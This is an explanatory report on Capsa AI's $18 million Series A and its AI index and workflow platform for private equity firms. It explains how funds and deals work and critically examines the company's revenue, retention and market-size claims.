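# Capsa AI's $18 million funding round and its AI platform for private equity

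## What did Capsa AI announce, and what do private equity firms do?

Capsa AI is a startup with offices in London and New York. It sells software to private equity firms and other managers of private capital, meaning investment outside the public stock and bond markets. Capsa calls the software an "AI operating system". It builds one searchable index over a firm's emails, files and deal records. The company announced on 9 June 2026 that it had raised $18 million, according to PYMNTS's *Capsa AI Secures $18 Million to Expand Private Capital Intelligence Platform*. UKTN's *Capsa AI secures £13.4m to build AI platform for private capital* gives the sum as £13.4 million.

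The money came in a Series A, which is usually a startup's first large funding round after its seed round. TX Ventures and Pivot Investment Partners led it jointly, and Bek Ventures also invested. The Next Web's *Capsa AI raises $18M to build the ‘AI operating system’* reported that all of Capsa's existing institutional investors, including Antler, Outward VC and Cornerstone VC, invested again. Some individuals also invested, but press reports name only Paul Forster, a co-founder of the job site Indeed. BusinessCloud described others only as coming from leading private capital firms and US companies. The round brought Capsa's total funding to $20 million, so it had previously raised about $2 million.

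Capsa plans to spend the money on expanding in the United States, hiring, and developing its product, according to Tech.eu's *Capsa AI raises $18M to expand its AI platform for private capital*. Its chief executive, Danyal Özdüzenciler (some outlets spell the name Oezduezenciler), had already moved to the United States permanently after the company opened its New York office, as Pulse 2.0's *Capsa AI Raises $18 Million Series A To Build AI Operating System* reported. Capsa then had 14 employees, and it wants more engineers and more sales and marketing staff. The product work covers the index and what Capsa calls its agentic capabilities, meaning the ability of an AI system to carry out a task of several steps, choosing and using tools as it goes. Press reports give no breakdown of the $18 million.

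They give no valuation either, so the size of the round shows little about how highly the investors rate the company. An $18 million investment would buy a fifth of a company worth $90 million after the investment, but only a tenth of one worth $180 million. Lewis Silkin, the law firm that advised TX Ventures, confirmed the amount and the two lead investors but published no terms. Capsa says that several of the world's largest private capital firms already use its software, but it has not named any. The company is also the source of its growth figures, including a 14-fold rise in recurring revenue over a year.

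Both lead investors gave similar reasons for investing. Krzysztof Bialkowski, a partner at TX Ventures, said in FinTech Global's *Capsa AI raises $18m Series A for private capital AI* that Capsa was building for the way funds find, investigate and monitor investments, and was "not a generic AI copilot". Dinkar Jetley of Pivot Investment Partners argued in a statement printed by Pulse 2.0 that AI software built for a single industry (often called vertical AI) will beat general tools in finance, because the work requires detailed knowledge of how the industry thinks and operates. Both investors have a financial stake in that view.

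### How a private equity fund works

Private equity is the best-known part of private capital. The Congressional Research Service's *Private Investment Markets* (2026) counts private credit, hedge funds, private real estate and venture capital alongside it, and puts the gross assets of all such funds at about $27 trillion in 2025. Capsa gives a lower figure for private capital, more than $15 trillion, presumably because it defines the term more narrowly. According to Pulse 2.0, Capsa's customers work in buyouts, in which a fund takes control of a company; growth equity, which usually means a minority stake in a fast-growing company; and private credit, in which funds lend instead of banks.

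A private equity firm invests mainly other people's money. It raises a fund, typically a limited partnership with a term of about ten years, and manages it as the general partner, or GP. The GP chooses the investments and has unlimited liability for the partnership's debts. The limited partners, or LPs, supply most of the money. They take no part in daily operations and, as the private equity firm EQT explains, can lose no more than they put in. *Private Equity and Capital Markets Policy* (Su, 2022), a report for the US Congress, lists the largest groups of investors as pension plans, other private funds, foreign institutions, insurers, American individuals and nonprofits. Together they held about 76% of the industry's assets in early 2021. Many people have money in these funds through a pension or an insurance policy, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's investor guide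 *Private Equity Funds*.

Each LP commits an amount of money, which the GP collects in stages as it finds companies to buy. When the fund sells a company, the proceeds normally go first to the LPs, until they have recovered their contributions and earned an agreed minimum return. After that, the GP takes a share of the profit, known as carried interest. A firm tries to raise a new fund every three to five years, so an established firm runs several funds at once and can have files from decades of deals.

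The companies come from many industries. Software, health care, financial services, real estate, industrial products and media all attracted large numbers of deals in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Private Equity in Selected Industries* (2026). The usual aim is to buy a controlling stake, make the company more valuable and sell it some years later. Su sets out the basic arithmetic:

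Company value = EBITDA × multiple

EBITDA stands for earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization, a common measure of what a business earns from its operations. The multiple comes from the prices similar companies have sold for. In Su's example, a company with EBITDA of $12 million is worth about $120 million if similar companies sell for ten times EBITDA.

Borrowing magnifies both gains and losses. Suppose a fund buys that company with $60 million from its LPs and $60 million of debt, and EBITDA then grows to $18 million. At the same multiple, the company is worth $180 million. After repaying the debt, the fund keeps $120 million, twice what it put in, ignoring interest and fees. Without debt, the same growth would have returned 1.5 times its money. If EBITDA instead halves to $6 million, the company is worth only the $60 million it owes, and the fund's stake is worth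 nothing. This kind of purchase is called a leveraged buyout. *Guide to Private Equity Deals and Process*, published by the deal-management software company DealRoom, says that firms typically aim to get back two to three times their money.

So a lot depends on two estimates, what a company will earn and what similar companies have sold for, and public sources have little information on either. According to the Congressional Research Service, the asset managers BlackRock and Apollo estimate that private owners hold around 80% of the American and European companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue. Private companies disclose much less than listed ones. A firm that examined a similar business three years ago may have prices and profit margins in its files that no public database contains, even if it decided not to buy the business.

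### One deal and the records it leaves

In an imaginary deal, a firm considers buying a maker of dental supplies. The deal starts with sourcing, the search for companies to buy. An investment bank acting for the owners emails a short profile. Someone at the firm replies, speaks to the banker and enters the company in the firm's customer relationship management system, or CRM, a database of contacts and possible deals. The profile and the replies stay in Outlook, Microsoft's email program, and there may also be a transcript of the conversation. *The best CRM for private equity in 2026*, published by Carta, which sells a CRM, says that software now transcribes most deal calls and investor meetings automatically, but that a person or a program still has to attach each transcript to the right contact, deal and fund.

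Firms drop most candidates at this stage or soon after. Simple Model's *Private Equity Sourcing Funnel*, by a former private equity professional, puts the usual ratio at about 100 opportunities reviewed for every one or two purchases. The author recalls that keeping the data behind such figures up to date was the most tedious part of the job. The ratio also means that most of the material a firm has reviewed concerns companies it never owned. Nobody has much reason to tidy those files, although they would help if the same company or a rival later came up for sale.

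If the dental company still looks attractive, the firm sends a letter of intent with a price and the main terms. Both sides can usually still withdraw at this point. The firm saves the letter in a shared folder, often in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing and sharing documents.

The next step is due diligence, the investigation of a company before an investor buys it or lends to it. This typically takes about three months, according to DealRoom. The seller opens a data room, a secure online store of confidential documents such as customer contracts, accounts, tax filings, leases and employment terms. Accountants, lawyers and consultants each review part of the material and write reports for the buyer. Meanwhile, the deal team builds a spreadsheet that projects the company's earnings and debt under different assumptions. The two sides exchange questions and answers through the data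 room or by email. The buyer usually loses access to the data room when the sale process ends, and the firm then has only what its staff downloaded or wrote down.

The team presents its findings in an investment memo, which makes the case for or against the investment to the partners who decide. The memo covers the price, the forecast, the risks and the plan for improving the business, and it may go through several drafts as the partners send back questions. It is the closest thing in the file to a statement of how the firm reasons. The decision itself is often less well documented. Minutes may record that the partners approved the deal at a certain price, or turned it down, without giving the argument that decided it. Capsa's founders focused their announcement on this gap. They wrote that what a fund has learned used to exist only in scattered systems and in people's heads, and that when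 those people left, the knowledge left with them.

If the partners approve, negotiating and drafting the purchase agreement takes about four months and closing takes about one more, according to DealRoom. That makes roughly a year from first look to ownership. The firm then holds the company for four to seven years and monitors it throughout. The dental company sends regular accounts and board papers, and the firm's staff copy the numbers into spreadsheets, compare them with the forecast in the memo and use them in reports to the LPs. At the end the firm sells the company, perhaps to a larger company in the same trade, to another private equity firm or through a stock market listing. This time the firm fills the data room for prospective buyers, a process that takes about eight months.

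A single deal runs for roughly six to nine years, from the banker's first email to the final sale. Some of the people who wrote the memo will have left by the time anyone asks why the firm accepted a particular risk. Whoever looks for the answer has to search the CRM for names and dates, Outlook for the discussion, SharePoint for the memo and the advisers' reports, and spreadsheets for the figures. CRM vendors describe the same problem. Carta's *Source and close deals faster with Deal CRM* attributes this to separate stores of data and staff who do not use the systems they have, and Affinity's *THE AI-FIRST PRIVATE CAPITAL CRM* advertises automatic capture of every email, meeting and note. These vendors have a commercial interest in describing the problem, but A Simple Model's complaint about tedious record-keeping comes from someone who had to do it.

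### What "AI operating system" means

Capsa's product is an index with workflows built on top. The index makes the contents of a firm's existing programs, including its CRM, Outlook, SharePoint and its own databases, searchable in one place, which Capsa calls a knowledge layer. The workflows are sequences of steps for jobs such as screening a new company, carrying out due diligence or monitoring a company the fund owns. Firms can build their own workflows, and the software traces its answers back to their sources, according to Vestbee's *Capsa AI raises $18M to build operating system for private capital intelligence* (2026). In the imaginary deal, an employee who received the banker's email could ask whether the firm had ever looked at the dental company or its rivals, and the software should find the old memo and any surviving record of why the partners said no. Capsa uses other companies'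 AI models to read and write, and can switch between them. The product doesn't control a machine's hardware or let other programs run on it, as an operating system like Windows does. Capsa's use of the term reflects its ambition to have a fund's daily work run through its software, and Özdüzenciler describes a platform that "encodes how a fund thinks and operates and then executes on it".

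## How did Capsa AI grow, and what do its own figures show?

### The founders and the seed round

Danyal Özdüzenciler and Callum Downie started Capsa AI in London to automate work that Özdüzenciler had done for years. He had been an investment banking analyst at Citi and Deutsche Bank and a senior associate at AEA Investors, a private equity firm, according to *Capsa AI*, a company profile on the jobs site Welcome to the Jungle. He took part in more than 50 due diligence processes. He was struck by how many nights and weekends went on tasks that needed little skill, he said in an interview for Capsa's investor Outward VC (Martin, 2024, *In conversation with Capsa.AI's co-Founder Danyal Özdüzenciler*).

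He left private equity to build his first startup, an on-demand fashion marketplace that he described as a cross between ASOS, an online clothes shop, and Gorillas, a fast grocery delivery company. To test the idea, he made the deliveries himself, cycling eight hours a day, seven days a week, through a winter. The business failed (it was presumably Sannders, which Welcome to the Jungle lists as his previous company). He concluded that he should work in a field where he had an advantage, and went back to due diligence.

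Downie, the chief technology officer, has a background in machine learning. He was an engineer at ThirdEye Labs and Standard AI, and before that at QinetiQ, a British defence technology company. *Why we invested in Capsa AI* (Finegan, 2024), an article for the venture capital firm Antler, lists his earlier projects as detecting security threats, preventing theft from shops and automating workflows. In one job he halved his team's spending on labelling the examples from which a model learns.

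The founders developed Capsa in Antler's UK residency, a programme for people who want to start a company. Antler was Capsa's first investor. Finegan wrote that four weeks after the founders joined, Capsa launched its product with private equity funds managing more than $9 billion. A product built that quickly must have relied largely on other companies' language models.

Published accounts date Capsa AI's founding to 2022, 2023 or 2024. Vestbee's *UK startup Capsa AI raises £1.7M seed round led by Outward VC* (2024) gives 2023, as does Antler's *Capsa AI*, a page on the investor's jobs site. Vestbee changed the year to 2022 when it covered the Series A. Crowdfund Insider's *Capsa AI Raises $18 Million Series A*, which drew on a company statement, gives 2024, as do Pulse 2.0, FinTech Global and The Next Web. None of these sources cites the UK company register, which would show when the founders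 incorporated the business.

The best-supported founding date is around January 2024. In its announcement of 5 September 2024, published by Nemitz (2024) in *Capsa AI raises 1.7 million pounds*, the company said it was eight months old. *Why we invested in Capsa AI* (Espinosa, 2024), Outward's own article, also dates the product's launch to eight months before September, which would mean the founders joined Antler's programme in December 2023. The year 2023 may come from counting the residency. Finegan's account implies a later launch, in about March 2024. None of the other sources supports 2022.

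The September announcement was for a seed round of £1.7 million, then worth about $2.2 million. Outward VC led the round, joined by Antler, Cornerstone VC and several individuals, including the investors Chris Adelsbach and Martina Pfeifer. It accounts for nearly all the money Capsa raised before its Series A. FinSMEs' *Capsa AI Raises £1.7M in Seed Funding* (2024) reported that the company would spend the money on hiring product engineers, entering new markets and building its own AI models.

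Neither Capsa nor its investors said how many customers it had in 2024. They instead gave the total assets those customers managed, but two investors gave different totals. In August 2024, Finegan put the total at more than $30 billion, across the United States, the UK and Germany. A month later, Espinosa put it at more than £30 billion (about $39 billion), in the UK and Germany only. The dollar figure is more likely to be right, because Özdüzenciler used it in his interview with Outward and the company used it in its announcement, though FinSMEs and Vestbee printed the figure in pounds.

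Neither figure is a good measure of the size of Capsa's business, because a firm that manages $20 billion adds $20 billion to the total even if it has bought the software for only one team of five. The rise from $9 billion to $30 billion within months could have come from one large customer.

### From a due diligence tool to an index of everything

In 2024, Capsa's product handled routine parts of due diligence. It extracted and combined financial figures from a company's records, analysed the company's financial performance, drew up company profiles and reviewed customer contracts. It also produced red-flag reports, which list problems that might lower the price or end the deal. Firms could restrict each user's access to particular deals. Finegan wrote that customers later used the software for more of the process, from the first screening of documents to legal analysis. Early customers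 gave it a satisfaction score of 90% and reported saving a fifth of their time on due diligence, but Capsa did not say how many customers it had asked.

Capsa already called this narrower product an "AI operating system" in 2024, when the index that the name now describes was still a plan. FinSMEs reported that Capsa would help funds make use of their historical deal data "in the coming months". Espinosa expected the company to extend the software from due diligence to finding deals, closing them and managing the companies a fund owns.

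By June 2026 Capsa had turned that plan into its main product, and its workflows had spread from due diligence to the rest of a fund's work, including the back office, as Tech.eu reported. An index of the firm's own emails and memos is useful on any working day, even to people who are not on a deal, while a due diligence tool is useful during a deal and reads mostly documents from the seller. The index takes longer to install because the software has to be connected to the firm's systems before anyone can use it.

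The change took Capsa into knowledge management, a field its lead seed investor had contrasted it with. Espinosa wrote in 2024 that Capsa stood out from "competitors focused solely on knowledge management" because it was part of a private equity firm's daily work. Two years later, Capsa's announcement centred on a "knowledge layer". The company still sells workflows, so it isn't focused solely on knowledge management, but its pitch now relies much more on the index.

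Capsa also seems to have changed its mind about building models. In 2024 it offered customers a choice of commercial models, open-source models and its own "proprietary" ones, and part of the seed money was for developing its own models further. Outward argued at the time that general models would give better results in an industry if they were trained further on that industry's data. By 2026 Capsa used other companies' models interchangeably, a design it calls model-agnostic, and The Next Web wrote that its advantage did not come from a model it owned. None of the reports mentions what happened to the earlier models.

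Özdüzenciler's interview suggests a reason. Asked what kept him awake, he said that Capsa had to build a platform that gained from new releases by companies such as OpenAI, "rather than one that is disrupted (or steamrolled) by it". A small company that trains its own model has to keep improving it or the next general model will overtake it, whereas a company that can switch models gets each improvement without paying to develop it. Capsa had about $2 million to spend on everything, so it could not have kept its own model competitive for long.

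In 2024, Espinosa expected the software to learn from a wide range of deals and improve as it processed more of them, giving Capsa a growing lead. That argument has also become harder to make, because Capsa now says it does not train models on customers' information. Mostly, each fund builds up its own index, which makes the product more useful to that fund but does not directly benefit others. Capsa's staff can still learn which workflows funds want and use that knowledge to improve the product for other customers.

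The company opened its New York office in 2026, and BusinessCloud reported that its growth accelerated rapidly that year. Across its customers, the index now covers millions of internal sources and tens of thousands of deals. A handful of firms could supply that many records. A firm that considers 500 companies a year would have files on 10,000 after two decades, so three or four such firms would be enough to reach tens of thousands.

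### Revenue growth and retention

Capsa's growth figures come from the company itself, and no outsider has published a check of them, though the lead investors presumably saw the underlying contracts before they invested. Pulse 2.0 printed the fullest set of figures, including some qualifying words that other outlets left out.

The most striking of Capsa's figures is a 14-fold rise in annual recurring revenue (ARR) over a year. ARR is the yearly value of the subscriptions in force on a given date, and it can differ greatly from the revenue a company received over the year. If a company has ARR of $100,000 for nine months, then signs several large contracts and has ARR of $1.4 million for the last three, its ARR has grown 14-fold, but its revenue for the year is $75,000 plus $350,000, or $425,000. The Next Web reported Capsa's figure as 14-fold "revenue growth", which is a different claim.

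It is also unclear what Capsa counts as ARR. Pulse 2.0 refers in one place to "booked" ARR, which usually includes signed contracts even if the customer has not yet started using the software or paying for it. Capsa said it had more large installations on the way in the United States and Europe. If the 14-fold figure is also for booked ARR, some of the growth may come from customers who were still waiting for the product.

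A year before the announcement, Capsa was less than a year and a half old, based on its most likely founding date. A few new contracts could have multiplied its revenue several times from such a small base.

Two other figures concern customers who stay. Net dollar retention, or NDR, compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same group paid a year ago:

NDR = (ARR a year ago + increases − reductions − cancellations) ÷ ARR a year ago

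Capsa put its net dollar retention (NDR), which counts only customers who were already paying a year earlier, at more than 122%. For every $100 those customers paid then, they now pay more than $122 as a group, even after subtracting losses from those who left or cut back. At that rate, a company's revenue would grow by more than 22% a year without any new customers.

An NDR of 122% can come from satisfied customers all spending more, or from large growth in one account. For example, ten customers who each paid $10,000 a year ago would produce that figure if all ten now paid $12,200. They would also produce it if eight still paid $10,000, one had left and one had expanded to $42,000. That one customer would then account for more than a third of the group's payments.

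The growth figure and the NDR together show how little of Capsa's revenue the NDR covers. Set ARR a year ago at 1, so that ARR now is 14. The old customers, who paid 1, now pay 1.22. The other 12.78 must come from customers won within the year, and 12.78 is about 91% of 14. In general:

Share of ARR from old customers = NDR ÷ growth multiple = 1.22 ÷ 14 ≈ 8.7%

So Capsa measured its retention on customers who bring in less than a tenth of its revenue. The calculation assumes that both figures cover the same twelve months and count ARR the same way, which Capsa has not said. The exact NDR makes little difference, since even at 150% the old customers' share would be only 10.7%.

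The percentages would be the same for a business of almost any size. The table applies them to three invented starting points.

| ARR a year ago | ARR now | From old customers | From new customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $700,000 | $61,000 | $639,000 |
| $200,000 | $2.8 million | $244,000 | $2.56 million |
| $500,000 | $7 million | $610,000 | $6.39 million |

The 22% expansion amounts to $11,000 a year in the first row, which one customer could produce by adding a few users, and $110,000 in the last, which is more likely to reflect decisions by several firms. With 14 employees, Capsa's revenue per employee would be $50,000 in the first case and $500,000 in the last. An investor would see these as very different companies, and nothing Capsa has published rules out either.

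Capsa's earlier funding provides only a loose check. From September 2024 to June 2026, the company ran on roughly $2 million from investors, or about $100,000 a month, plus whatever customers paid. If an employee costs $10,000 a month including overheads, 14 employees cost $140,000 a month. So either customers were covering a good part of the wages by 2026, or most of the staff had joined recently. Antler's undated listing, from when Capsa was at the seed stage, gives a staff of one to ten, which fits the second explanation but does not rule out the first.

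The renewal rate is the share of customers who renewed when their contracts ran out. FinTech Global and BusinessCloud reported it as 100%, without conditions. Pulse 2.0 reported a narrower claim of 100% "among eligible customers in its target market". "Eligible" presumably means customers whose contracts had come up for renewal. Limiting the figure to the target market would exclude any customer who left but whom Capsa no longer regards as typical, such as a consultancy or a very small fund that signed up in 2024. Capsa has not said whether it had any such customers.

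A perfect renewal rate also means little without knowing how many customers were due to renew. If each customer had an 80% chance of renewing, a group of three would all renew about half the time, and a group of twenty about once in 87 times. Capsa was young and most of its revenue was new, so the number of renewals was probably closer to three than to twenty.

More than half of Capsa's booked ARR is on multiyear contracts. These make income more predictable, and a firm that signs for several years has probably considered the purchase with some care. But they also delay evidence of whether customers will renew. If old customers account for under 9% of ARR, at least 41% comes from new customers on multiyear contracts. A two-year contract signed in the twelve months before the announcement runs until at least June 2027, so this share of ARR cannot come up for renewal before then unless the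 contracts contain break clauses. Any one-year contracts from the same period end between June 2026 and June 2027.

### Use, trials and the missing numbers

Capsa reported that about 70% of its users are active in a given week and about 40% on a given day. These rates may be better evidence of the product's value than the renewal rate, because they can include new customers and because people can stop using software long before their employer's contract ends.

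Together, the two rates give a rough idea of how often people use the software. If 40 out of 100 users open it on each of five working days, that makes 200 daily visits a week. Divided among 70 weekly users, that is nearly three days each. This would be regular use, and probably more frequent than if people used the tool only during due diligence. The estimate assumes that the 40% is an average over working days and that hardly anyone uses the software at weekends.

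Capsa's 70% active rate is impressive if it counts everyone for whom a firm has bought access. If it counts only people who have logged in at least once, it leaves out everyone who never tried the software, and a firm that paid for 200 people could have an excellent rate even if only 20 had ever logged in. Capsa has not published which definition it uses, or whether a user must ask a question to count as active or only open the program.

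The company also said that it has never lost a paid proof of concept "to a competing platform". A proof of concept is a trial in which a customer tests the software on its own records before deciding on a full contract, and Capsa charges for at least some of them. The claim excludes only losses to rival platforms, so a fund that tried Capsa and then bought nothing, or decided to build its own tool, would not count as a loss. A good record in paid trials would be some evidence of demand, because a fund that pays for a trial is more serious than one that accepts a free demonstration, but Capsa has not said how many trials it ran or how many led to a contract.

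The founders did all the selling, and the company spent nothing on paid customer acquisition such as advertising. This kept the cost of growth down, which helps explain why Krzysztof Bialkowski of TX Ventures praised Capsa's "capital efficiency". But the growth figures reflect sales by a chief executive who used to do his customers' job. Part of the Series A will pay for sales and marketing staff, most of whom will not have that background, and the figures don't show how well such a team would do.

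Most of these figures would be much more informative if Capsa disclosed its ARR in dollars and its number of customers. At an ARR of $2.8 million, ten customers would be paying an average of $280,000 each, and losing the largest could undo months of growth. A hundred customers would be paying an average of $28,000 each, so Capsa would depend less on any one of them, but most might have bought the software only for a small team. The customer count would also limit how many renewals could be behind the 100% figure.

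Some startups publish such numbers. Fortune (2026) reported that Vanta, which sells security compliance software, has $300 million in ARR and more than 16,000 customers, including Snowflake, Atlassian and Duolingo. That averages nearly $19,000 a year per customer, and anyone can ask the named companies what they think of the product. Vanta is far larger than Capsa, and young companies often keep their revenue private, partly so that rivals and customers can't use it against them in negotiations. Private equity firms may also not want sellers or competitors to know which tools they use. Capsa could still publish its number of customers without naming them.

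## How much time do private equity firms lose to searching, and does AI recover it?

Capsa argues that private capital firms have far more information than their staff can find and use. It says the industry manages more than $15 trillion, three times as much as in 2015, and that the volume of data doubles every three years while staff numbers grow more slowly. It also estimates that an investment professional loses more than 500 hours a year to manual search and analysis, which costs the industry about $35 billion a year. Press reports of the funding round repeated these figures and named no source except Capsa. Independent data support the growth in assets, but the $35 billion estimate is probably too high.

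### Where Capsa's figures come from

Private capital firms managed $4.6 trillion in December 2016, according to *Private equity firms head for recruitment drive* (Fitzpatrick, 2017), which used data from Preqin, a research company that tracks private funds. The $15 trillion figure is slightly more than three times that amount. *Can PE firms focused on purpose-driven investing do the same for hiring?* (Hitscherich and Larson), a report by EY and Columbia Business School, also describes a tripling, from $3.8 trillion to $11.4 trillion over roughly the decade to 2022.

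Some evidence supports the claim that staff numbers have lagged behind. Hitscherich and Larson give the example of Blackstone, one of the largest firms. In about a decade to the end of 2021, its assets grew from $210 billion to $880 billion and its staff from 1,780 to 3,780, so assets per employee roughly doubled. The amount each employee had to read didn't necessarily double, because a fund can invest twice the money by buying larger companies, and rising prices increase its assets without adding documents.

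The claim that data doubles every three years has no known source. At that rate, a firm would have about 13 times as much data in 2026 as in 2015. Storage use could well have grown that much, since one recorded video call can take up more space than thousands of memos, but this would not make an old memo 13 times harder to find.

The 500 hours may come from an older claim that private equity professionals spent 25% of their time on repetitive due diligence tasks, since a quarter of a 2,000-hour working year is 500 hours. Espinosa, writing for Outward VC, and Finegan, writing for Antler, both made that claim in 2024 and put the average cost at £50,000 a year per professional. Both firms are Capsa investors, and neither writer cited a survey or explained the calculation.

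If that is the origin, the description of the lost time has changed along with the product. In 2024 the hours were described as going on repetitive due diligence, but by June 2026 UKTN was describing them as "manual search and analysis". Analysis is a large part of an investor's job, so the 500 hours should not all be counted as waste. Capsa has not published how many of them go on searching.

Investors with nothing to gain from Capsa's sales also describe trouble with disorganised data. Raoul Hughes, whose firm invests in both debt and equity, said at a conference in May 2026 that its data had been "all over the place", according to the transcript in the Milken Institute's *Private Equity* (2026). In ION Analytics' *Private equity seeks to institutionalise internal AI capabilities*, an investor at a Chinese firm complained of files scattered across personal laptops. TechIntelPro's *Allvue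 2026 GP Survey* reported a survey in which only 8% of firms rated their own data as well organised, integrated and reliable. Many firms therefore have trouble with scattered records, but nobody seems to have measured how many hours they lose to it.

### Testing the $35 billion

The 2024 figures make it possible to check the industry total. UKTN's conversion of $18 million to £13.4 million implies an exchange rate of about $1.34 to the pound, which makes £50,000 about $67,000. Then:

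$35 billion ÷ $67,000 per person ≈ 520,000 people

Published headcounts are much lower. In 2017, Preqin estimated that private capital firms, including real estate and infrastructure funds, employed almost 200,000 people, about 108,400 of them in private equity. Preqin's *Private equity firms continue to add to headcount* raised the total to 250,000, and Pai (2019) reported that estimate in *250,000 people worldwide working in the private equity industry*.

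The industry has grown since then. IBISWorld puts employment growth in American private equity, hedge funds and similar vehicles at 4% a year between 2021 and 2026. If Preqin's 250,000 had grown at that rate for seven years, the total would now be about 329,000. Reaching 520,000 would have required growth of 11% a year.

These counts also include accountants, lawyers, human resources staff and others who don't work on deals. Their share of staff has generally risen since 2021 (Cambridge Associates, 2026). The last row of the table assumes that half of all staff are investment professionals.

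| People counted | Number | Cost at $67,000 each | Cost per person needed for $35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff, 2017 (Preqin) | 200,000 | $13 billion | $175,000 |
| All staff, 2019 (Preqin) | 250,000 | $17 billion | $140,000 |
| All staff, 2026, at 4% growth | 329,000 | $22 billion | $106,000 |
| Half of those staff | 164,500 | $11 billion | $213,000 |

On Capsa's own assumptions about hours and cost, then, $11 billion to $22 billion is easier to defend than $35 billion.

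Counting more firms or assuming higher pay would bring the estimate closer to Capsa's total. Hitscherich and Larson cite a PitchBook figure of more than 40,000 private capital investors worldwide, compared with about 10,000 firms in Preqin's 2019 estimate. Preqin found that the smallest firms had 13 employees on average, and 40,000 firms of that size would employ 520,000 people, though this again counts everyone who works there. A loss of £50,000 for a quarter of someone's time implies a full cost of £200,000 a year (about $269,000), which may be too low for the largest firms. But to reach Capsa's total with 250,000 people, the average full cost would have to be $560,000 a year, including junior and support staff.

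Capsa has not published its method, so it may have used a different one. Espinosa's 2024 article put the potential market at more than £10 billion (about $13 billion), equal to £50,000 for each of 200,000 people. That is well under half of the figure Capsa now uses.

Software companies could earn only part of these totals. If software recovered a fifth of the $11 billion to $22 billion, the time saved would be worth about $2 billion to $4 billion a year, and funds would pay only part of that for the software. That would still be a very large market for a company with 14 employees.

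### How many firms want AI, and how many use it

As evidence of demand, Capsa cites survey findings that 47% of LPs are closely monitoring how their fund managers adopt AI and that 75% of GPs plan to invest in AI and digital transformation this year.

The 47% probably comes from the LP Perspectives Survey 2026, whose main results appeared in Private Equity International's *LP Perspectives 2026* (December 2025). Private Debt Investor's *LPs have mixed feelings about AI* summarizes the survey and uses the same phrase, "closely monitoring", but gives no percentage. It applies the phrase to LPs who "remain cautious", in contrast to others who feel positive about AI. If this survey is the source, the 47% may partly measure worry. An LP who fears that a manager will leak confidential data or rely on a faulty summary would have good reason to monitor that manager closely.

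Other evidence suggests that LPs do want to see some use of AI. Alternative Credit Investor's *LPs unanimous on importance of GPs demonstrating AI capabilities* (2026) reported on a survey by the communications firm Edelman Smithfield, in which every LP said that a manager's ability to demonstrate AI capabilities matters when they decide where to invest. They also wanted concrete evidence and no exaggeration of AI's role in decisions. Their unanimous answer doesn't show how much weight they give AI capabilities compared with past returns.

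The 75% figure has no clear origin. The closest numerical match is in Juniper Square's *From promise to proof*, a 2025 survey which found that 75% of private equity firms were using or piloting AI, rather than planning to invest in it. Allvue Systems' *2026 GP Outlook Survey Report* (2026) is nearer in meaning. It was conducted with the research firm Coalition Greenwich and drew on interviews with 102 leaders at private equity, private credit and venture capital firms in North America, the UK and the Benelux countries. It found that 62% expected to invest prominently in AI within 12 months. Both Juniper Square and Allvue sell software to the industry, and Allvue chose people involved in their firms' technology decisions, who may be keener on technology than their colleagues.

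Far fewer firms have made AI part of their normal work. S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026) surveyed private equity firms, venture capital firms and LPs in February 2026 and found AI most widely adopted in due diligence, where 31% had somewhat or fully integrated it. PostTrade 360's *AI finds its foothold in private equity but mostly in due diligence*, which quotes the full report, puts the figure at just under one in four GPs, perhaps because it leaves out other respondents. Juniper Square's result is higher largely because a firm with a single trial under way counts as "piloting".

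Only 27% of GPs in the same survey called AI effective at creating value in due diligence, the best score for any activity. Majorities called it ineffective for finding deals (64%) and for monitoring companies the fund owns (75%). However, most firms had barely installed AI in those areas, so many respondents were rating tools they hardly used. They were also rating the tools of early 2026, and newer ones are better. The most common obstacle was a lack of expertise (49%), ahead of data privacy (43%) and doubts about accuracy (38%).

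These results count against Capsa's claim that firms lack only the right software, but they support its choice to begin with due diligence, which is still the task where fund managers are most likely to say AI helps.

### Time saved by deal teams

Early users of Capsa's software reported in 2024 that it cut due diligence time by 20%, which Finegan described as an average. This is the only published figure for time saved with the software, and neither investor who published it explained how the users had estimated it. A deal team can't easily know how long due diligence would have taken without the software, because every target is different.

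It's also unclear what the 20% is a share of. If it applies only to the 500 hours of repetitive work, the saving is 100 hours a year per person, worth about $13,400 at the rate Capsa's investors used. If it applies to all due diligence, someone who spends half of a 2,000-hour year on it would save 200 hours. Either way, the software would recover less than half the time Capsa now describes as lost. Capsa has not published a newer figure.

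Reports about other AI tools describe much larger time savings on single tasks. In Mergermarket's *Private markets managers step up AI adoption but pace varies* (2026), an executive at a private credit firm described an analyst who used Anthropic's Claude to build a complete cash-flow model for a bundle of loans in two hours instead of several days. PYMNTS reported that the private equity firms Charlesbank and Brightstar use AI agents to review investment memos in minutes instead of hours. These examples are believable, but people tend to share their best results, and neither account includes the time spent checking the work.

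Savings on a whole deal are smaller, because software doesn't shorten every part of it. Jesse Thomas, who leads data science at the private equity firm Advent, told ION Analytics that about the first 70% of any due diligence analysis is similar across targets in the same sector. Advent produces this part automatically, leaving staff more time for the rest. Thomas said this saves at least one round of revision, which is hard to convert into hours.

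The most careful study of how investors use these tools covers venture capital, which backs young companies. For *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Venture Capital* (2026), Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues interviewed 30 people between May and December 2025, at firms that already made substantial use of AI. The interviewees said AI sped up both finding and investigating companies. One firm's system narrowed about 1,000 leads a week to a few dozen.

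Several of these firms had also built something close to what Capsa sells. They indexed call transcripts, old memos and earlier analyses, then reused them when a deal progressed or a company came back for money. The interviews show that such an index is practical and that investors choose to use it, but the researchers deliberately chose enthusiastic adopters and did not measure how much time the index saved. A buyout firm also has years of accounts and contracts to examine, while a venture investor may have little more than a pitch and a conversation with the founders.

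A convincing test would give the software to randomly chosen deal teams and compare their logged hours with those of the other teams. A large firm could do this during an ordinary rollout. None of the surveys or studies of fund managers described here used this design.

### AI in the companies that funds own

Much of the discussion of AI in private equity is about its use in the companies a fund has bought. A dental supplier, for example, might use AI to answer customers or write software. This can make more money than faster due diligence, but Capsa's index of the fund's own records contributes little to those gains.

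Pete Stavros of KKR said at the Milken Institute conference that the firm was running 130 live AI experiments in the 225 companies it owned. He said the benefit was averaging 5% of EBITDA, far below the 50% he thought people might expect from the headlines. For a company with EBITDA of $12 million that sells for ten times that amount, a 5% gain would add $600,000 to yearly earnings and $6 million to its value. By comparison, recovering all 500 hours for each member of a ten-person deal team would be worth $670,000 a year. Stavros did not explain how KKR measured the 5%, and some of the experiments may not last.

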